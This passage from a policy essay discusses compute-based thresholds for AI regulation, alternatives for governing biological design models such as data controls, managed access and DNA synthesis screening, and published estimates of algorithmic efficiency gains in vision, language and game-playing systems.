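None of these thresholds came with a yearly rate of decline. The Commerce Department expected to update its figures "as necessary and appropriate". Encode asked it to re-evaluate them regularly, and Bloomfield and colleagues proposed giving regulators some freedom to change which models the thresholds cover. The department even suggested in the Federal Register that updates might limit how many additional companies had to report as the industry grew, which would require raising the threshold.

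A cap therefore has to fall over time, while officials who want to keep their workload manageable will be tempted to raise a reporting threshold, since a fixed one covers more developers every year as they use more compute. Anyone who turned the order's 10^23 threshold into a declining cap would first have to decide which capability the cap was meant to prevent, because the order did not specify one.

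They would then need a measured value of g, the yearly efficiency gain, for that capability. The growth in training compute that Epoch reported can't be used for this, because it shows how much more compute developers chose to use, not how much less they needed for the same result. Someone would also have to choose what to measure. Biological models predict structures, propose new proteins, estimate how strongly molecules bind and find the switches that control genes, and efficiency could improve at a different rate for each task. The tests that matter most for a cap are those closest to dangerous abilities, and researchers have good reasons not to publish them.

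If a biological model's abilities depend heavily on scarce experimental results, a new dataset could sharply reduce the compute needed for a dangerous capability within months, and a schedule based on a smooth yearly rate would not account for that drop. Drafters would need either an emergency power to lower the biological threshold, like the Director-General's in the draft by Scher and colleagues, or a rule about sensitive data alongside the threshold. They would also need a workable definition of a biological model.

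A biological threshold would become difficult to enforce sooner than one for language models. If it started at 10^23 FLOP and fell threefold a year, it would drop below the draft's monitoring line of 10^22 after about two years. Even before any reduction, the sixteen H100s that the draft lets anyone keep undeclared could perform 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks. To enforce a biological cap at that level, inspectors would have to track much smaller groups of chips, many of them in university laboratories.

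## The case for controlling biological models without compute limits

Several researchers want governments to control the data used to train biological models, access to the finished models, or the synthetic DNA needed to physically make a design, instead of policing the chips in university laboratories.

Moulange, Langenkamp and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, describe four problems in regulating these tools. Regulators cannot easily tell which tools are harmful, and compute limits do little to control them because the models are small. Universities and start-ups in many countries develop the tools, so a regulator would have to watch far more developers than it would for chatbots. Many developers also publish the weights, which lets users remove safeguards.

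RoseTTAFold, a popular program that predicts protein structures, is an example of a small model. It has 130 million parameters and took four weeks to train on eight of Nvidia's V100 chips, at a cost of about $10,000 in 2023. Even eight of the faster A100s that followed, running at their rated speed, would have performed only about 6 × 10^21 FLOP in that time, so the run falls below the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring starts in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Sixteen H100s could repeat it within five days.

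Compute may also matter less in biology because it cannot replace missing data. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) contrasts biology with chess and Go, where the rules are fully known and a system can improve without new data. Most of the rules of biology are unknown, so a model has to learn them from laboratory measurements. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion after surveying 1,196 models released since September 2024. It thinks that data availability and quality limit progress more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for abilities that could be misused. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, since Epoch had compute estimates for only a small subset of the models.

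Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made a broader objection in 2024, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. This is a particular problem for a cap that declines at a fixed rate, because it assumes that the relationship changes at a steady, known speed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), like Heim and Koessler, would use compute only as a first filter. It expressly rules out using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, which is how a cap uses it.

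Defenders of thresholds reply that regulators have nothing better yet. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which answers Hooker directly, argues that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until government agencies can evaluate AI risks well, and that asking developers to register large models does little harm. This defends registration well but supports a ban much less, and the same paper accepts that rules restricting what developers may do with a model need careful cost-benefit analysis.

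Defenders of compute governance concede more in biology. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the case for governing AI through compute, but lists specialised low-compute models with dangerous capabilities as a limit of this approach. Moulange and colleagues claim only that compute controls will fail for "most" biological design tools. Their argument is weaker for the largest protein language models, such as xTrimoPGLM-100B, which took at least about a hundred times as much compute as RoseTTAFold.

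### Controls on new pathogen data

The Johns Hopkins proposal of 2024 treated sensitive data as a better sign of danger than compute. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with that proposal, develops the idea further. It proposes controlling some data before any AI developer obtains them, on the grounds that computing power and programming skill are now easy to obtain, whereas biological data remain expensive and take expertise to produce. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking fifty years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering.

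The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to how much they might help a model to acquire dangerous abilities.

| Level | Data, in general terms | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Unrestricted |
| 1 | General sequence and structure data on viruses of animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with logs of use |
| 2 | Data on the behaviour of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with accredited identities |
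| 3 | Data on what makes viruses that infect humans more harmful | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more harmful than the known forms | Screening of users beforehand |

The rules would cover only newly created data. Before starting an experiment, the lead researcher would classify the data it would produce, and an expert committee would review the classification within a guaranteed time. An independent Pathogen Data Board, with members from AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, would write the criteria and directly review the most worrying kinds of experiment. Researchers could appeal. Unlike many American rules on laboratory safety, these would also bind privately funded scientists. Governments would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because rapid sharing then does more good than harm.

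At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would send their code to the system, and staff would check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY in England already gives researchers access to health records this way. The system would also prevent the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data from leaving, so controlling the data would control the models too.

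These rules would apply equally to a developer with one chip and a developer with ten thousand. There is some evidence that they would affect what models can do. A version of ESM3 trained without viral proteins did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. Evo 2, a genome language model from the Arc Institute, performed poorly at predicting the effects of changes in human viruses after its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect complex organisms. Both developers removed a very broad category of data, so the results support the idea that data matter, but they do not show that the laboratory measurements in the upper levels matter most, which is the main assumption behind the five levels.

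Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues describe the levels as hypotheses and note that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will replicate and spread. If large models can learn enough from plentiful sequence data, restricting scarce measurements will achieve less, and the levels will have to change.

Better algorithms could weaken data controls by learning more from public data, or by needing fewer measurements, which would make a smaller leak more dangerous. A fall in the compute needed for training would not directly weaken them, because a developer would still need the restricted data. No published decline rate exists for progress in data efficiency, so the Board would have to review the levels regularly and rely on its own judgement.

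The National Academies object, more basically, that risky data are hard to define. Researchers cannot easily work out which features of the training data lead a neural network to a particular prediction, so they cannot identify in advance a few data points whose removal would stop a model from predicting, say, greater virulence but still let it predict that a virus used in a vaccine is harmless. The main alternative is to exclude large amounts of data, which the Academies think would probably hinder research and would be impractical, because models depend on those data for their abilities.

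Supporters of data controls can reply that they do not want to exclude anything from science. Approved researchers could still train models on restricted data, including models for vaccines, and the controls would apply to kinds of experiment, so nobody would have to predict the effect of a single data point. This reply answers the objection about lost research better than the one about defining which data to restrict. A committee would still have to guess what a future model might learn from a planned dataset when deciding whether it belonged at level 2 or level 3. The most the Board could do is write criteria that scientists can apply without guessing, such as the family of virus, the property under study and the quantity of data.

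Secure environments also have a mixed record. All of Us, a large American health research programme, lets approved scientists analyse its data online but not remove individual records. They can build models inside the system but cannot take them out, and the programme bans training outside models on its data. The National Academies doubt that it is a suitable example for governing AI training data, but they think it shows that an institution can keep a whole workflow, from data to tool to users, inside one controlled system. Doing this at the scale of AI training would be expensive, and Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues want Congress to pay for it.

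The controls would miss data that are already public and data from countries without similar rules. The second gap is serious because open datasets cross borders instantly. In the United States, the natural starting point is the existing review of dangerous experiments, which Moulange and colleagues suggested extending to experiments that produce sensitive training data. A new federal policy on high-risk research also calls for monitoring AI dangers, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

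### Managed access to models

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own server and offers access only through it can decide who uses the model. Moulange and colleagues call this structured access. The developer can check identities, much as banks must under anti-money-laundering rules, and it can monitor requests, filter answers and cut off anyone who behaves suspiciously. These controls don't depend on how much compute the model took to train.

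Very few biological models work this way. Epoch AI found that developers had published the weights of about 23% of the models in its survey and the code needed to run 58% of them, while 3.8% were available only through a controlled interface. It found documented safeguards in 95% of the leading language models but in 1.4% of the other biological models, which implies about seventeen models. Epoch's definition of safeguards included access restrictions, filters, the removal of dangerous training data and several other measures.

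Critics of this approach can argue that a system used by so few developers is no substitute for a legal limit. But the figure comes from Epoch's survey of the whole field, which includes many programs for designing ordinary drugs, and a model that poses no danger does not need safeguards. Epoch relied on published papers, so it would have missed any precautions that developers did not describe. It also did not assess whether the safeguards worked.

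The low count mainly reflects what developers do when nobody requires anything of them. Supporters of managed access can fairly say that a law or public money might change this. Hosting a model securely costs more than many university groups can afford, so Moulange and colleagues want governments to provide shared systems for it. A law could also focus on a small number of developers. About one in five models in Epoch's survey is a fine-tuned version of an earlier one, and 58 of these 253 fine-tuned models come from a single family of protein language models, ESM-2. If developers kept the most capable future base models on controlled servers, they would retain some control over the models built from them. It is too late to do this with ESM-2, which is already widely distributed.

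Published weights are the main gap in managed access, because nobody can recall them. Developers of biological models seldom filter outputs, the usual method for chatbots. About a third of those with safeguards rely on removing sensitive data before training, but Epoch warns that this is a weak safeguard once the weights are public.

Controlled access has its own drawbacks. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), points out that outsiders know less about the abilities of models that companies keep private, which makes those models harder to govern. Controls can also fail quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to vetted cybersecurity partners, and reports of unauthorised access appeared within days.

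Commercial interests may nevertheless achieve some of what regulation would. According to Teran, companies such as Isomorphic Labs increasingly gain their advantage from private data and do not let outsiders use their latest models. This restricts access to some of the most capable tools, but for reasons unrelated to biosecurity, and a company could reverse the decision whenever that was profitable.

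Managed access, like a fixed compute cap, becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because keeping a model on a server helps only while other people cannot train an equivalent. Compute was never much of an obstacle to training a model like RoseTTAFold. Managed access to a small model therefore gives lasting protection only if the data or skill needed to reproduce it is scarce.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

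A biological design can do no physical harm until somebody makes it. Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from outside companies. Companies that screen their orders check each one for sequences associated with pathogens or toxins and ask who the customer is. If they find a worrying sequence, they investigate the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. This screening covers designs from a chatbot, a protein model or an unaided scientist, and the company does not need to know what compute or data was used to produce them.

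For years, screening of synthetic DNA orders in the United States was voluntary. Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, describes it as largely an honour system (Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*). A provider that skips the checks saves money, fills orders faster and may take business from providers that run them. The federal government began to use its research funding as leverage with ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which required scientists with federal life-science funding to buy only from providers that followed its rules.

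The White House replaced that framework on 5 November 2026. The new policy takes full effect in October 2027 and allows federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). Suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems, whereas the earlier framework relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. Apart from limited offline use, new benchtop machines must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

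The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, and a later president could change it. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted whether NIST would receive enough money for the work, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed the policy and hoped it would lead companies to screen every customer.

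The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen both orders and customers, and would set up a programme at NIST for testing biosecurity tools, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill on 29 January 2026, with Senator Amy Klobuchar as co-sponsor. Every provider selling to American customers would have to comply, and auditors would test whether the screening worked, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*.

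Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November 2026. NTI wants its sponsors to merge it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The proposal has unusually wide support. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening.

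A national law might also spread screening abroad without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign providers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own versions. A compute cap is at a disadvantage here because it needs agreement between rival governments from the start.

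Even so, screening is unlikely to cover every provider soon. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity foundation that funded Epoch's survey, wants more than 80% of DNA providers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests (Monrad and colleagues, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the field only just met the first target, almost one in five providers would still not screen both orders and customers.

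DNA screening also becomes less reliable as biological models improve, though this has little to do with how much compute was used to train them. Most systems look for sequences that resemble known pathogens and toxins, and AI can help to design sequences that have the same function but little resemblance. Screening for function would address this, but it is much harder. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, wrote on 2 October that the American standard would switch to function on 13 October, although the promised guidance on how to apply it had not appeared. The November policy makes NIST responsible for writing standards and maintaining the list of sequences of concern.

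Unlike a compute cap, screening can get stronger as algorithms improve, because the companies that check orders can use better models too. Whether they keep pace with the designers depends on money and regular testing, and improvements to screening can't be scheduled in advance by a formula, as a declining cap can.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University sees screening as one of many tools, partly because synthetic DNA is not the only route to a dangerous pathogen. She would spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would help in both natural and deliberate pandemics. Moulange and colleagues include similar spending among their 25 proposed measures. Such spending does not depend on anyone identifying the dangerous model, dataset or order beforehand.

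## Measured efficiency gains in vision, language and game playing

Published rates of efficiency gain range from under 2x a year in image recognition to 8x a year in Go. Much of the difference seems to come from how researchers measured efficiency. Two studies that used nearly the same method, one on images and one on text, found almost the same rate, about 2.5x and 2.7x a year, with wide margins of error. For game playing, the evidence on training compute consists of two comparisons over a year or less, which is too little to support a yearly rate.

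Researchers have used two main methods to measure efficiency gains. In a direct comparison, they choose a result an old system achieved, train newer systems until they match it, and count the operations each one needed. In a statistical estimate, they collect many published models and fit an equation that predicts performance from training compute, data and date. The effect of the date shows how much better a later model does with the same compute and data. A direct comparison needs fewer assumptions but covers one target at a time, while a statistical estimate draws on far more models but depends on how well the equation describes them.

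### Image recognition

Hernandez and Brown directly compared how much compute different networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the ImageNet test photographs. Hernandez and Brown took fifteen later designs, most of which they trained themselves from public code with standard settings, and noted when each one first matched that score. They calculated the compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of training images and the number of epochs (complete passes through the training set).

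AlexNet took 90 epochs at 0.77 billion operations per image, while EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 design, took 4 epochs at 0.39 billion. It needed about 22 times fewer epochs and half as many operations in each, a 44-fold saving over seven years. Among earlier designs, GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer epochs but 2.6 times as many operations in each, for a net saving of 4.3-fold. ShuffleNet used 5.5 times fewer operations per epoch and about a quarter as many epochs, for a 21-fold saving.

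The 44-fold figure depends on when AlexNet's training stopped. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 epochs, and the last 28 epochs added only 0.3 percentage points. If training had stopped at 62 epochs, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain. Over seven years, that would lower the yearly factor only from 1.7 to 1.6.

The choice of learning-rate schedule had a larger effect. The learning rate sets how far a network's parameters move at each adjustment, and the standard recipe cuts it tenfold at fixed points in training. Many of the newer networks matched AlexNet in the same epoch as the first cut. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule for every network except AlexNet, which often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold. At 1.7x a year, that equals between one and three years of progress. Their count also covers only the final training run, so it excludes the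 compute spent on the automated search through many possible designs that produced EfficientNet.

A statistical estimate two years later gave a much faster rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, collected ImageNet models from research papers and estimated each one's training compute from the paper's own description. Their equation combines an effective compute budget with an effective data budget. The compute part is

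C = a + y × t + c × ln(F)

where F is training compute and t is the number of years since 2012. The coefficient y measures how much one year of better methods adds at constant compute, and c measures how much extra compute adds. Better methods therefore do the work of a doubling of compute in ln 2 × c/y years. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated c at 0.154 and y at 0.159, which gives about eight months. When they repeated the calculation on resampled versions of their data, the average was 8.95 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months. In yearly factors, that is 2.5x, with a range from 1.4x to 10x.

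The interval is wide because the dataset was small and uneven, and very different coefficients fitted it almost equally well. The interval includes the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Erdil and Besiroglu also found no clear improvement over time in how well networks use data. The gains in image recognition came mainly from networks needing less compute, so they may not carry over to fields where data are scarce.

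Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why their rate is faster. One is that Hernandez and Brown chose a low accuracy as their target, which early networks can reach with a modest amount of extra compute. The other is that re-training old networks with modern software gives them the benefit of later improvements, such as faster libraries for the chips. This second reason matters little for a cap counted in FLOP, because faster libraries, like cheaper hardware, don't change the number of operations. Software improvements may even have made the nine-month figure slightly too fast. Where Erdil and Besiroglu had to infer compute from training time, they often assumed that the chips ran at 30% of their rated speed. If software made better use of the chips over the years, some of that gain would look like a saving in operations.

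### Language

The earliest language figures come from translation. Hernandez and Brown estimated that Seq2Seq, a 2014 system, took 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP to train. In 2017 the transformer reached the same quality of English-to-French translation with 61 times less compute, a fifth of the way through a training run of 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP. It also matched GNMT, Google's 2016 translation system, with nine times less compute about a year later. Both comparisons end with the transformer, a major new design, so they mostly reflect the effect of one invention. A comparison that started in 2017 could easily have shown a slower rate.

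Ho and colleagues, whose team included Erdil and Besiroglu, replaced these comparisons with an estimate from 231 models. Their measure of performance was loss on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. They started from a known scaling law, in which loss falls as the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D increase:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β

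They then assumed that better methods multiply a model's effective size N and effective training data D by constant factors each year. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the product of the two factors gives the yearly saving in compute, from which they calculated a halving time of 8.4 months. They tried around 90 versions of the equation, and the ten that predicted best gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with a range from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

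Erdil and Besiroglu estimated a halving time of 8.95 months for image recognition. This is the fairest available comparison with language, because both teams treated better methods as a yearly increase in effective resources and used published models instead of retraining old ones. The two halving times differ by about half a month, far less than either margin of error. This difference is no reason to think that efficiency improves faster in language than in image recognition, but the data would also fit either rate being twice the other.

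The language estimate has its own weaknesses. If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, better methods had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute, but Ho and colleagues observed no saving above 10,000-fold in their data. They could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text. Developers also adopted new methods and larger budgets at the same time, so it is hard to tell which improved the results. When the researchers removed the transformers to test whether progress was steady without them, the remaining data were too noisy to show any trend. Their estimate also excludes everything developers do to a model after pre-training.

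### How much of the language gain depends on scale

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold figure. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they trained small transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most single improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They also compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. All the improvements together, including the switch from the LSTM, cut compute 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap.

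The researchers added rough estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better training text, better ways of splitting text into units, and networks that use only some of their parameters for each word. The total gain was still under 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

They attribute most of the gap to scale. When they trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew as the loss target became harder. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer at an easy target and 29 times as much at a harder one. Extending both curves gives the transformer a 77-fold advantage at the compute notable models used in 2017, and a 352-fold advantage at the 2023 level, which they put at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data contributes a further factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements a factor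 of 2.6. Multiplied together, the 2023 transformer advantage and these two factors give a gain of about 3,360-fold, and the switch to the transformer accounts for 72% of it on a logarithmic scale.

Gundlach and colleagues convert this into a growth rate of 2.1x a year, against 2.8x a year in the study by Ho and colleagues. The real gap is probably smaller, because the rates cover different periods. A 3,360-fold gain gives 2.1x a year when spread over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues calculated their 22,000-fold gain from 2014. Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, the two totals correspond to about 2.5x and 3.0x a year, which is close for such different methods.

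The reconstruction depends on a long extrapolation. The largest networks in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and nobody has trained an LSTM at the 2023 level to check the 352-fold figure. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, while few have tried to do the same for LSTMs. A well-tuned LSTM might do better, which would shrink the transformer's advantage.

### Newer estimates

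Two estimates from late 2025 use tests of what models can do instead of their loss on text, so they include some of the gains made after pre-training. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a person would need, that the model completes half the time. Whitfill and colleagues assume that

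growth in time horizon = e × (growth in compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

where e is the effect of extra compute alone. They estimated e from two families of openly released models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama 3.1, took the growth in compute from Epoch AI's estimates, and solved for the remaining term. The result was about 3.5x a year. They advise caution because two families may not represent the rest of the field.

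The other estimate relies on standard tests, or benchmarks. Most of these become too easy within months or a few years, so no single one covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then modelled capability as k × ln(F) + b, where F is training compute, k is the effect of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of

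g = e^(Δb/k)

where e is now the base of natural logarithms. Among the most capable models of each date, Δb was 0.297, and the average k was 0.168, so g is about 6.

This result is very sensitive to k, which the researchers took from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. The second generation implies a gain of 4x a year and LLaMA 3.1 implies 20x. A low k means extra compute helped little, so the equation attributes more of the improvement to algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues don't know why LLaMA 3.1 gives such a low k, and they trust it less than the other values. Across all three generations, the range is 1x to 50x a year. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms for their size instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9x a year, with a range of 3x to 40x.

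Efficiency may therefore have improved faster since 2023, but these estimates don't establish it. Whitfill and colleagues, who also include post-training, got a figure close to the old one, and the wider range of Ho, Denain and colleagues contains every language rate described so far except the 60x discussed below. Neither estimate covers models released in 2026.

### Why catching up with an old model looks faster

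The statistical estimates try to measure how much developers gain from better methods at any given level of compute. Another approach is to measure how little compute a later developer needs to match a particular earlier model. For models released between 2023 and 2025, this approach gives much faster rates, roughly 16x to 60x a year depending on how an analyst averages the results across capability levels. The 60x at the top of the range that Barnett cites is probably a rate of this kind. Such comparisons are informal and unstable, with rates of a few-fold a year at some capability levels and thousands-fold at others.

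A follower has good reasons to need much less compute than the first developer to reach a given level. The first developer may have used compute wastefully to get there early, while later developers know that the result is possible and often roughly how to get it. They can also train a small model on a larger model's answers, a technique known as distillation, and the small model's total doesn't include the compute that went into the larger one. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore left distilled models out of their main estimate. Including them changed the estimate only from 6x to about 5x a year, but companies often don't disclose whether they used distillation, so the researchers may have missed some cases.

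Some of the apparent saving also comes from shifting compute from training to use. Reasoning models work through many steps before answering, which improves their scores without a larger pre-training run. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but it makes the models much more expensive to run. Newer models may also have trained on questions that resemble the benchmarks, which would raise their scores without a matching gain in ability.

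Catching up is not always this fast. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 1.7 a year. Their networks all learned from scratch on the same photographs, without a stronger model to copy. The high recent rates are therefore probably due in good part to stronger models that already existed, and a cap would make such models scarcer.

### Games

One of Hernandez and Brown's two comparisons between game-playing systems was between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which DeepMind developed about a year later. AlphaZero used an estimated 4.4 times less compute in total, and it matched AlphaGo Zero's strength after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps. It therefore needed about 8 times less compute to reach that strength (4.4 × 700,000/390,000). Hernandez and Brown didn't have enough information to include the version of AlphaGo that preceded AlphaGo Zero.

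The other comparison involves OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the team video game Dota 2. Two months after its main match, OpenAI had trained a new version from scratch to the same skill with a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the saving would be more than 15,000-fold, which is implausible. Part of the fivefold saving came from a more stable task. The first system had to keep adapting because the game's publisher changed the rules about every two weeks during its ten months of training, while the second trained only on the final version.

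Hernandez and Brown warn that the Go figure reflects one group's progress over a short period, which is a different sort of trend. The same warning applies to the Dota figure. They conclude only that the long-run rate for games would still exceed the rate for image recognition even if, over the following five years, Go programs improved just threefold and Dota programs fivefold. This calculation doesn't show that the improvements happened.

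Work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, covers longer periods but measures efficiency in samples, or steps of experience. According to Ho and colleagues, Dorner (2021) used published training curves from Atari video games and simulated physics tasks to measure how many samples a program needed to reach a fixed score. The number halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task and the score. Dorner attributes this partly to programs that reuse old experience or learn a model of their surroundings.

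Both techniques can require more computation per sample. A program that replays every game ten times needs fewer games but performs more operations on each, so its total compute may fall slowly or rise. Sample efficiency matters most where experience is hard to collect, as with a robot, whereas a developer can often generate more samples easily in a simulated game. Dorner's sample-efficiency rates convert to 1.6x to 5.3x a year, but they can't be used as rates of decline in FLOP.

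### Why the measured rates diverge

The table gives the results as yearly factors, with a range in brackets where the researchers' intervals allow one.

| Domain | Fixed target | Yearly factor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7 (1.6 if AlexNet's training stops early) | Hernandez and Brown |
| Images, about four years | Accuracy of ResNet-50, a later network | 1.6 | Hernandez and Brown |
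| Images, from 2012 | Accuracy, by statistical fit | 2.5 (1.4 to 10) | Erdil and Besiroglu |
| Translation, 2014–2017 | Quality of Seq2Seq | 3.9 | Hernandez and Brown |
| Translation, about one year | Quality of GNMT | 9 | Hernandez and Brown |
| Text, 2012–2023 | Loss, by statistical fit | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) | Ho and colleagues |
| Text, 2012–2023 | Loss, rebuilt from separate inventions | 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues |
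| Language models, to 2025 | Time horizon | 3.5 | Whitfill and colleagues |
| Language models, to 2025 | Score across 38 benchmarks | 6 (1 to 50) | Ho, Denain and colleagues |
| Go, about one year | Strength of AlphaGo Zero | 8 | Hernandez and Brown |
| Dota 2, two months | Skill of OpenAI Five | No usable rate (5-fold in two months) | Hernandez and Brown |
| Atari and simulated physics | Score, counted in samples | 1.6 to 5.3, not in FLOP | Dorner, reported by Ho and colleagues |

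Even if there is no lasting difference between domains, this spread could come from differences in the performance target researchers chose, the amount of compute at which they measured, the money and effort going into each field, or whether they measured one team's progress or a whole field's.

The level of the target matters at the extremes. Erdil and Besiroglu used their equation to calculate halving times for several levels of ImageNet accuracy, this time counting only a network's single best guess. The compute needed halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, every 5.4 months at 84%, and every 0.67 months at 88%, which was just above the accuracy of the best networks of the time trained without extra data. That last figure would mean a gain of more than 200,000x a year. It is so large because the equation predicts that early methods could hardly reach 88% with any amount of compute, so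 almost any later method looks like an enormous saving.

The accuracy target matters much less within the ordinary range. Hernandez and Brown found a halving time of 16 months at AlexNet's level and 17 months at the higher level of ResNet-50. The choice of target can't explain why their rate is slower than Erdil and Besiroglu's. AlexNet's single-guess accuracy was about 63%, and at 60% Erdil and Besiroglu's equation gives a halving time of 7.7 months, less than half of Hernandez and Brown's 16. A likelier cause is that Hernandez and Brown stopped training each network as soon as it matched AlexNet. Developers tune networks for final accuracy, so stopping early understates what newer designs could do.

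Hernandez and Brown suggest that efficiency often improves fastest before a capability first appears, because the inventions that make it possible can greatly reduce the compute it needs in one step. They guess that scaling up an earlier game-playing program to AlphaGo's level could have taken a thousand times more compute than AlphaGo did. Studies of existing systems cannot measure these early gains, yet a compute cap is meant to prevent capabilities that nobody has reached yet.

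Algorithmic efficiency may have improved more slowly for images than for language partly because image models were trained with less compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, better language algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by only about 20-fold in a decade, or about 1.3x a year, which is slower than any rate in the table. AlexNet took 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP to train by Erdil and Besiroglu's count, while the language models of 2023 used more than ten thousand times as much.

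However, the evidence that gains grow with scale is contested. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer gives a 6.6-fold saving at 10^22 FLOP and a 7.2-fold saving at 10^25, so the saving hardly grew. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 352-fold saving near 10^22. Ho and colleagues assumed that the transformer reduces loss by a fixed percentage and that old and new designs scale the same way, which leaves little room for a growing advantage. Gundlach and colleagues allowed the scaling curves to have different slopes and found that they did, but only in small experiments. Ho, Denain and colleagues lacked the data to test the question for recent models.

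If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a single yearly rate also depends on the older system used for comparison. Their example is transformers that use only part of the network for each word. As these are trained with more and more compute, their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold. Efficiency measured against the LSTM would therefore appear to keep improving even if nobody invented anything new.

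Investment probably explains why all these rates are high, but it explains less about why they differ. Hernandez and Brown picked tasks that had attracted a lot of money and research and where everyone agreed that progress had been large. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a survey that found little or no improvement in about half of all algorithm families. Fields with less money, perhaps including parts of biology, might progress more slowly.

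For images, language and games, though, the effect of money is hard to detect. Private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. If money strongly drove efficiency, efficiency should have improved faster as investment grew. Ho and colleagues tested for this by splitting their data at each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every split, but the difference was clear only for 2017, the year the transformer appeared. Their data were too sparse to detect a small acceleration, and none of the studies records how much research effort went into each domain.

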